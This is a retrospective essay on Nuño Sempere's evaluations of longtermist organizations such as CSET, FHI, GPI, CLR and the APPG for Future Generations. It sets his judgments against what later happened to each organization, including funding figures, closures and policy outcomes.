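Sempere read CSET's work closely because he was concerned that it could do harm. When Open Philanthropy made the grant that founded CSET, it wrote that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature. A think tank that drew attention to AI and security could prompt such involvement, though Open Philanthropy believed CSET shared its caution. Sempere worried that attention to AI might also feed an arms race. He concluded that CSET had mostly communicated carefully. He also thought the Trump administration was likely to take punitive action against China anyway, so expert advice on how to do it was unlikely to have made things worse. He was less comfortable with some of the research, which argued for keeping foreign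 talent and protecting America's lead in chips. Both aims seemed good to him, but they rested on the assumption that the US was in an "AI race" with China.

That argument covers what CSET said about a policy that was coming anyway, but not the attention itself. If the danger is that politicians begin to see AI as a contest between nations, careful and well-informed testimony could add to it as much as reckless testimony, and perhaps more, since people would take it seriously.

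Sempere also thought that CSET could come to look partisan, because some of its recommendations, such as openness and welcoming skilled immigrants, divided the two US parties. If too many of its recommendations were like these, or if it never backed a distinctly Republican position, a future Republican administration might stop listening to it. He did not estimate how likely this was.

His comments on CSET's hiring seem inconsistent with the CSER section. CSET had been able to grow quickly because it does not look specifically for effective altruists, and Sempere counted this as a strength that other longtermist organizations lacked. He acknowledged that some of its hires might not share longtermist aims. But his whole complaint about CSER was that it had researchers whose work did not fit those aims. The difference may be justified, since a think tank can direct its staff toward chosen topics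 in a way that a university center often can't, but Sempere gave no reason for it. He also never sorted CSET's staff as he had sorted CSER's.

Sempere ultimately relied on the judgment of CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy. CSET published no annual review for him to start from, and he described his understanding of how policy work has an effect as "particularly fuzzy". Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million at the beginning of 2021. Without the second grant, he wrote, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable, but he would have been fairly uncertain whether it was a good bet compared with the alternatives. Open Philanthropy probably knew things about CSET that he didn't, but it was also judging its own earlier grant, and $8 million is a modest addition to $55 million.

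Sempere suggested a better test: wait until the end of Biden's first term and count how many of CSET's recommendations for the new administration had become policy. That term ended in January 2025, so anyone can now do the count. At least one recommendation from the testimonies became policy. A witness had urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to support export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the US government restricted sales of such equipment and advanced AI chips to China. This is some evidence that CSET was recommending policies the government was willing to adopt, but weaker evidence that the government adopted them because of CSET. A reader who worries about an arms race might also count the controls as a harm.

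### Why Sempere wanted the parliamentary group to grow

The UK Parliament recognizes all-party groups, such as the one for Future Generations (APPGFG), but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for the staff who organize them.

Sempere took most of his facts from the group's own report for March 2019 to May 2020, *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, by weeatquince (2020), the forum name of Sam Hilton, who ran the group with Caroline Baylon. Hilton wrote that the group had grown from 23 to 75 members but had not yet changed any government policy. Its one significant success was persuading the House of Lords to set up a one-year committee on how the country prepares for risks. The report cited research finding that governments carry out about 40% of what select committees recommend.

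Sempere was impressed by the group's low cost, which he put at roughly $40,000 for one full-time employee during 2020. The report gives £38,000 over 15 months for about one full-time post, which is £30,400 a year, or a little under $40,000 at the exchange rates of the time. His figure is therefore about right, even though most of the period was in 2019. But the report also estimated the real cost at about £80,000, counting what Hilton and Baylon could have earned elsewhere. Sempere thought the staff should probably be paid better, which would have made the group less of a bargain.

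He found the lack of policy changes forgivable. No ambitious longtermist program for government existed yet, so the group had little to push for. Once somebody wrote one, a group that already knew how Parliament worked would have a head start of more than two years.

Against this he set three ways in which the group could do harm:

- Parliamentarians who first met longtermist ideas in a clumsy form might resist better versions later, which effective altruists call "poisoning the well". Sempere thought this unlikely, and worth some risk for an early start.
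- Leaders who were good at lobbying and research might be bad at running a staff of 20, and by then it would be awkward to replace them. This mattered only if the group grew a lot.
- The group might keep a more capable one from forming. He took this more seriously, and thought something similar might have happened with the Iodine Global Network, a charity possibly too weak to build strong national groups yet too large for anyone to start a rival comfortably. But he believed that effective altruism had too few people with policy expertise, so there was probably nobody better waiting.

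He therefore favored expanding the group, and wrote that it would be at the top of his list if it wanted to grow and had someone to hire.

Sempere's main reservation about the parliamentary group was its closeness to CSER, and he would have preferred its advisers to come mostly from FHI. But the group owed its existence partly to CSER. A Cambridge PhD student and her co-authors had proposed it in a paper supervised by CSER researchers. Cambridge's submission to the research assessment credits CSER with creating the group, while the group's own history says that students set it up with CSER's support. On either account, Sempere's good opinion of the group should count partly in CSER's favour.

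### What became of the parliamentary group

The group had already tried to expand when Sempere recommended it. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) reports that Hilton failed to raise the money, took another job offer in February 2021, and cut his work for the group to one day a week. Sempere's post appeared four months later. As Aird had noticed, it said little about funding needs, so it left out the failed fundraising, which was the most important thing for a donor to know.

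The group quoted the evaluation's passage about the group's low cost in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), presenting it as an independent assessment but leaving out the reservation about CSER. By then the group had 108 members and had spent £63,500 in 13 months on about 1.7 full-time staff.

They also claimed two policy successes. Both came before Sempere's post, but he was relying on a report from the previous August. In March 2021 the UK government promised to review how it assesses risks, and by May there were plans for a commissioner to represent future generations in Scotland. Hilton scored these results in 2021 and again in December 2025. The second figure in the table is the group's share of all the outside work behind the change, and the last is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group.

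| Result | Scored in | Importance | Share of the work | Would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of UK risk assessment | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| | 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish commissioner | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

The 2025 score for risk assessment also covers the House of Lords committee. By then the government was assessing some risks over five years instead of two, but its public register still left out very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanoes. Scotland had no commissioner and probably would not get one soon. The scorer was judging his own work, but he lowered four of his six figures, which makes his judgments easier to believe. They suggest that Sempere was right to expect something from such a low-cost group, and that the effects were smaller than they looked in 2021.

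The group then collapsed for a reason other than the three Sempere had given. Baylon became its only staff member, and its work shifted toward her interests in defense, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 she left for the US to care for her family. The group did not have enough steady funding to hire a replacement, and it lost its registration that March. By November 2025 it was running events again, but it still had not published its long inquiry into policymaking.

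The group had not always been so short of money. The EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. Sempere saw the low budget mainly as a bargain, but it was also the group's biggest weakness, because a group with one employee stops when that person does. His worry that the group might crowd out better organizations looks mistaken so far, since Hilton found that others, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had kept up the pressure on the government after the group stopped.

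### FLI's campaigns and its "hat"

Sempere thought the parliamentary group was unlikely to poison the well. In his section on the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he described a case where someone may have done so.

FLI is a Boston-area nonprofit whose founders include the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded CSER. It had organized the Asilomar conference, which produced principles for beneficial AI, and had recently announced a $25 million grant program funded by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sempere looked most closely at its campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. As he understood the plan, FLI would raise awareness, press governments and international bodies for a ban, and learn from the attempt how to prevent an AI arms race.

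The campaign raised awareness. FLI's film *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of small killer drones, reached a million views on YouTube. But no ban seemed to be coming. Sempere quoted a 2018 talk by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who said that many important people in international security policy had received the film poorly, which made it harder for the people behind it to reach them. Baum's account is secondhand, and he named nobody. But it describes how the film was received by the people whose support a ban would need, which the view count doesn't measure.

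Sempere also doubted how much of an organization FLI was. Its website listed seven core staff, then nine by the time he finished writing, and five of the nine mentioned other jobs. FLI claimed to work on five issues, from nuclear weapons to climate change, and he expected real progress on all of them to require a larger team. Colleagues had told him that FLI was less an organization than "a hat which sometimes people wear". There is some support for this in Cambridge's submission to the research assessment, which describes FLI as "volunteer-run" in a passage meant to show CSER's influence on it. A small staff is less of a problem for giving away Buterin's money, since a few people can distribute a large sum. Sempere did not assess FLI as a grantmaker.

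He ended up unsure how valuable policy work was in general, how valuable FLI's had been, and whether FLI meant to continue it. FLI has since continued its policy work, but the other two questions remain open. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew worldwide attention, but the leading labs did not pause. *Slaughterbots* had also reached a large audience without getting FLI what it asked for, though an open letter can still change what politicians are willing to discuss later. The letter is weaker evidence about whether FLI was still a hat, because a handful of part-time staff can organize one.

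## Judgments built on reputation, self-assessment and general expectations

Sempere judged the remaining six organizations mostly by other people's opinions, or by what one would expect of any organization of their kind.

| Organization | What carried the most weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Its own annual review | Valuable, but unclear whether it should expand |
| FHI | Its status, and favorable reviews by Larks | Well regarded, not really evaluated |
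| GPI | The opinion of people Sempere respected | Fairly uncertain |
| CLR | How much attention other longtermists seemed to pay it | Unsure, and not enthusiastic about its research plans |
| Rethink Priorities | Its earlier research on animals | None |
| Simon Institute | What usually happens to new organizations | Probably worth funding for two years |

### 80,000 Hours judges itself

Sempere wrote that he was "deferring a lot" to 80,000 Hours' evaluation of itself, and he began by asking whether he could generally trust the judgment of its co-founder Benjamin Todd. 80,000 Hours reported that all of its programs were working well and that it was probably among the largest sources of new talent for longtermist work. It planned to add 4.5 FTEs in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022, which would expand its staff of about 19 by 63% in two years.

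80,000 Hours mainly tracked how many people changed careers because of its advice. Its unit was the "discounted, impact-adjusted peak year", roughly a year of productive work in a high-impact career, with later years counting for less. But in the same review it wrote that career changes probably captured only a minority of its value. Most of its past impact might have come from turning the effective altruism movement toward longtermism. Sempere thought that, if so, a review centered on career changes was "misguided", and he compared it to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

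Sempere warned that, in his experience, estimating the total by measuring the career changes and scaling up leads to large errors. If career changes are "a minority" of the total, they could be 40% of it or 10%, which would make the total 2.5 or ten times the measured part. Scaling up is also little help in judging expansion, because new career advisers might add to the measured part without doing much for the rest.

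The best objection to 80,000 Hours' self-assessment was therefore in the self-assessment itself, which is a reason to trust it. 80,000 Hours also volunteered that it was probably less cost-effective at introducing people to effective altruism than the most successful writing, such as the blog Slate Star Codex. Still, the admission about career changes partly served its own interest. An organization looks more important and is harder to criticize if it says that most of its impact is where nobody has measured it. Moving a whole movement toward longtermism is also an achievement only if longtermism is right, and 80,000 Hours was not a neutral judge of that.

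Sempere ended up uncertain about the value of expanding 80,000 Hours, though the review was meant to support only that decision. His later prize for estimates of recommended career paths addressed part of this uncertainty, but not the organization's influence on the movement. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go well.

### FHI's status

FHI had no annual review for Sempere to defer to. Its latest quarterly report covered January to March 2020, more than a year before the post. Sempere thought a yearly review would help FHI plan and help outsiders judge it, though he conceded that an organization could write one just to impress donors. David Manheim, a contractor for FHI's biosecurity team, replied in the comments that FHI had discussed explaining publicly how its work was supposed to have an impact, but that this would have taken a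 lot of effort and had not been a big priority.

Sempere already strongly expected FHI's researchers to be committed and thoughtful, and browsing their work hardly changed his view. He referred readers to Larks's favorable reviews of the research on AI safety, AI governance and "macrostrategy" (the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future). He could not judge the biosecurity papers because they were too far outside his expertise. That left him with FHI's reputation, which he called "a lagging indicator", meaning it reflects what an institution did some years ago. He asked whether FHI owed almost all of its status to a handful of very valuable projects, but did not answer.

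Sempere gave one number, guessing that FHI's associates and affiliates multiplied its base impact, "whatever that may be", by between 1.05 and 1.5. They would then account for between 5% and 33% of the total, and the upper end doesn't fit his description of their contribution as small but significant. The multiplier also can't produce an estimate of the total while the base is unknown.

Sempere was also surprised that FHI's biosecurity team was so small, and thought that failing to expand it might be a mistake. Manheim pointed out that the team was larger than its web page suggested. It worked with summer fellows and Oxford PhD students whom FHI did not officially employ, and with people who held joint positions elsewhere. A former head of the team had moved to Open Philanthropy and coordinated projects with the team from there. FHI had also hired people it had not yet listed. This doesn't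 settle whether the team was big enough, because it's unclear how many full-time staff the part-time collaborators were equivalent to.

### The freeze that FHI's reputation concealed

Neither man mentioned that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a much bigger obstacle to expansion. FHI's closing statement dates the start of the freeze to 2020. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), by the journalist Tom Ough, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the faculty allowed occasional exceptions, which would explain the new staff Manheim knew about. On either account, the freeze was in force when Sempere wrote that FHI "seems to be continuing" to expand.

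Sempere also told donors that FHI was probably not short of money, but might be a good place to donate for anyone who disagreed or who wanted to take some of the funding burden off Open Philanthropy. FHI could barely use the money it had, which undercut this advice. The FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that a large part of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 was never spent, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze it.

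The situation at FHI got worse within weeks of the post. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough read, he praised the intellectual leadership of FHI's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the team whose work Sempere had singled out as particularly valuable, left Oxford the same year to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI's staff peaked at about 40 just before the pandemic and had shrunk to its 2017 size by June 2022.

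In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The university gave no specific reason in its public statement. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute. In January 2023 Bostrom had published and apologized for a racist email he wrote in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it accepted that the apology was sincere, and Bostrom said the university had told him the email played no part in the closure.

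FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy, which they measured in a unit called the "Oxford". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account. But Sandberg accepted some of the responsibility, writing that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked at FHI and later became CSER's founding executive director, said that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative."

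Sempere could not have foreseen all this from FHI's status, because its reputation varied between groups. Longtermists and some politicians admired it, and in 2021 the British prime minister quoted its researcher Toby Ord at the United Nations. Oxford's philosophers, who controlled its hiring, seem to have thought much less of it. Status is also a lagging indicator, so it is most misleading when an organization has just passed its peak, as FHI had in June 2021.

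An annual review might not have helped much either. Bostrom complained that Cotton-Barratt's letter, which eventually reached the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement, set FHI back administratively by about a year. A director who believed that would have been unlikely to describe the conflict in a public report. Manheim and Aird both had ties to FHI and commented at length on the post, but neither mentioned the freeze.

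Sempere did ask some of the right questions, including what would happen to FHI's operations, whether they would "substantially bottleneck" the institute, and how much of a donation would go to Oxford. He also noticed that a separate foundation could give FHI's staff money outside the university's control. He would probably have learned more about FHI's prospects from a private conversation with one of its administrators than from its publications.

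### GPI and the uses of prestige

GPI published an annual report, which Sempere recommended reading in full. He was "confused" about the value of GPI's research papers, though people he respected had told him that some were great. He did not name the people or the papers.

His own contribution was a list of ways in which academic philosophy might do good:

- **Donations.** A subtle change in a large funder's philosophical views could redirect a great deal of money.
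- **Consensus.** If academics came to accept longtermism, governments would have a firmer basis for longtermist policies.
- **Prestige.** Parliament may listen to an Oxford professor on future generations even if the professor made their name in an unrelated and abstruse dispute.
- **New projects.** Philip Trammell's work on "patient philanthropy", which means investing money now to give more away later, might lead to a fund that does this.
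- **Teaching.** Professors could give courses on longtermism and bring in students.
- **Safer AI.** Extreme clarity about ethics and decision theory might help developers, though this did not seem to be GPI's focus.

Sempere thought GPI was mainly trying to build consensus, and was hiring economists partly for the prestige. But hiring them can bring prestige even if their papers are useless, so praise for the papers is poor evidence of whether this strategy works. Publications in leading journals and the later careers of young researchers would be better evidence, and anyone can check both.

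The Global Priorities Institute's (GPI's) record looks good on both. Its closing page lists papers in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and 14 places that alumni of its program for future economics PhD students later won at universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT. In economics, which Sempere expected to be the more valuable side, it is harder to tell how much credit GPI deserves. The listed papers in the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*, two of the field's most selective journals, are all by affiliates rather than GPI's own staff. The affiliates might have written the same papers without GPI, so the problem Sempere had with FHI's affiliates applies here too.

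GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It gave no reason on its closing page, and the cause remains unclear. The same faculty had housed FHI, but that doesn't show that GPI closed for the same reason. In November 2024, Ough had cited GPI as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as "less zany" and "more academically legible" than FHI.

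The confidence of GPI's main backers gave no warning of its closure either. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,065,000 to GPI following earlier support in August 2022, and later recommended two more totaling £2,395,000. A funder's approval shows that it liked the work at the time, but is weak evidence of how long the institution will last. GPI's papers and the economists it trained may well outlast it, but a donor who was paying for a permanent base in Oxford did not get one.

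### CLR and its former fellows

Sempere labeled his section on CLR "Confused" and wrote that a fair evaluation of its research on preventing suffering probably required a deep understanding of that work, which he lacked. He relied instead on signs of how others had received it. CLR's research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems had drawn few comments on the Alignment Forum, where someone had argued that one of its planned topics was not especially neglected. He had the impression that CLR was "fairly disconnected" from other longtermist groups, although its recent move to London might help.

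Aird, who had spent three months at CLR as a summer fellow, disagreed. He named six people with links to both CLR and other organizations, himself included. One had spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another had moved to FHI, and a third now ran EA Funds, which distributes donations. This shows that CLR was not socially isolated, but four of the six had left, and people can change jobs within a small field without anybody reading their old employer's research. Sempere's evidence about the missing comments was thin, but it bore more directly on whether the research had any influence.

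Aird had a stronger answer to Sempere's question of whether CLR's research is useful only to people who give special priority to reducing suffering. He argued that a future full of suffering is also bad on other longtermist views, and that much of CLR's work on AI could also reduce the risk of extinction. He would seriously consider donating to CLR even if he gave no weight to suffering-focused ethics, as long as it could use the money.

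Sempere had praised CLR for mentoring young researchers, and former fellows agreed in the comments. Aird said he had learned a lot there. Another former fellow, antimonyanthony, said the fellowship was probably the best career decision they had made, and attributed 60–70% of the benefit to the people they met. Gooen welcomed these accounts but cautioned that people with bad experiences were less likely to post, for fear of giving offense. Aird agreed, and added that current staff might also keep quiet to avoid looking defensive. He also noted that several fellows from his year had since gone to work at CLR, which is better evidence than a favorable comment.

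Sempere was skeptical about CLR's work on malevolent leaders, because requiring politicians to take psychopathy tests seemed politically hopeless. He thought proposals might have to wait for a crisis like Watergate. The commenter MichaelStJules suggested starting with a local ballot initiative, publishing test results instead of barring anyone from office, and letting politicians choose one of their testers to prevent abuse. These are sensible ways to make the idea less threatening, though a skilled manipulator might be good at passing the test.

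The section also contains a misleading comparison. CLR expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on 13.7 FTEs, and commenters on a draft found this surprisingly large compared with 80,000 Hours, which had about 19 FTEs and spent roughly $3 million.

| Organization | Budget | FTEs | Budget per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR (2021, planned) | $1.83 million | 13.7 | about $134,000 |
| 80,000 Hours (2020) | about $3 million | about 19 | about $158,000 |

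CLR cost about 15% less per person. The commenters may have meant that CLR was big for such a little-known group, which is fair but isn't a sign of waste. Sempere had just called CLR particularly transparent about its budget. Publishing clear budget figures exposed CLR to a criticism that organizations that didn't publish theirs avoided.

### Rethink Priorities: a team too small to judge

Sempere declined to evaluate Rethink Priorities' longtermist work, the only part of the organization he considered. It had recently hired Linch Zhang and, part-time, Aird for this work. Sempere wrote that with so few people he would be judging individuals, and that they had not been there long enough for their output to be representative. He gave a similar answer when a commenter asked him to review the Center for Reducing Suffering, another small group.

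This fits his view that organizations are open to criticism but private people deserve more protection. He had been less careful with CSER, where he sorted 23 individuals into categories, but he published only the totals. A total covering only two researchers would not have kept either of them anonymous.

Sempere instead offered a general expectation. Rethink Priorities had done outstanding research on whether invertebrates can suffer, which suggests that its later work would be good too. But exceptional results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so he expected the longtermist research to be somewhat less impressive. The new team consisted largely of different people working on different subjects, so the invertebrate research is an even weaker guide than he allowed.

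Zhang then supplied figures, on the grounds that costs are easier to evaluate than the quality of research but stay invisible unless somebody publishes them. He estimated the labor that the longtermist team would use during 2021, leaving out any new hires:

| Who counts | Calculation | FTE-years |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Zhang, Aird and a colleague who changed teams | about 1.9 |
| Plus paid interns | 3 FTEs for a quarter of a year: + 0.75 | about 2.65 |
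| Plus one volunteer | Half-time for two-thirds of a year: + 0.33 | about 3 |

The team looks 57% more productive per FTE-year if one counts only employees instead of everyone. The interns were there mainly to find out whether research suited them and to give their managers practice, so counting their time against the year's research seems harsh. But a donor who wants to know the full cost should include them. The staff numbers Sempere used for the other organizations depend on similar choices, and most came without a breakdown like Zhang's.

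Rethink Priorities was still active in 2026, as QURI's sponsor.

### The case for funding the Simon Institute for two years

The Simon Institute was so new that it had almost no record, so Sempere wrote about new organizations in general. He guessed that their success follows a long-tailed distribution, such as a Pareto, in which a few achieve far more than the rest. A new organization might be one of those few, so its expected value starts high. For most, it drops sharply once some evidence of their performance appears, which he thought might take about two years. A funder should therefore support many new organizations and soon stop funding most of them.

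Here is an example with invented numbers. A funder starts 20 organizations, each costing $200,000 a year. Nineteen produce work worth $50,000 a year, and one produces work worth $4 million. The average value is $247,500 a year, which is more than the cost, so each new organization looks worth funding as long as nobody knows which one is the exception. The table shows the results after ten years.

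| What the funder does after two years | Total cost | Total value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 20 | $40.0 million | $49.5 million | 1.2 |
| Keeps only the exceptional one | $9.6 million | $41.9 million | 4.4 |
| Keeps one, and picks correctly half the time | $9.6 million | $26.1 million | 2.7 |
| Keeps one at random | $9.6 million | $11.9 million | 1.2 |

Dropping the 19 saves about three-quarters of the cost and loses only 15% of the value. The funder could spend the savings on three more rounds of newcomers. But the advantage depends entirely on being able to tell the organizations apart. As the last row shows, a funder who picks at random gets no more per dollar than one who keeps them all.

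Sempere raised this problem himself. Silicon Valley investors can look at revenue and user numbers, which are fairly reliable early signs of success, while longtermists have only uncertain ones. The example suggests that this weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, since even a funder who is right half the time gets more than twice as much per dollar. A harder problem is that two years may be too short for some kinds of work. The parliamentary group had no policy change to report in 2020 but claimed two by the following spring, so anyone judging it by its results in 2020 would have closed it just before those changes came.

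Sempere also could not see how to build a healthy culture around closing most organizations so quickly. Good candidates might avoid jobs that will probably end in two years, and those who take them have a strong incentive to spend the second year trying to look successful. That would make the early signs the plan depends on unreliable.

Sempere thought that funding the Simon Institute for its first two years seemed valuable, though he was not very certain. His reasoning would support almost any new longtermist organization, so it gives a donor no reason to choose this one. The institute continued beyond those two years and came to specialize in international AI governance, particularly at the United Nations.
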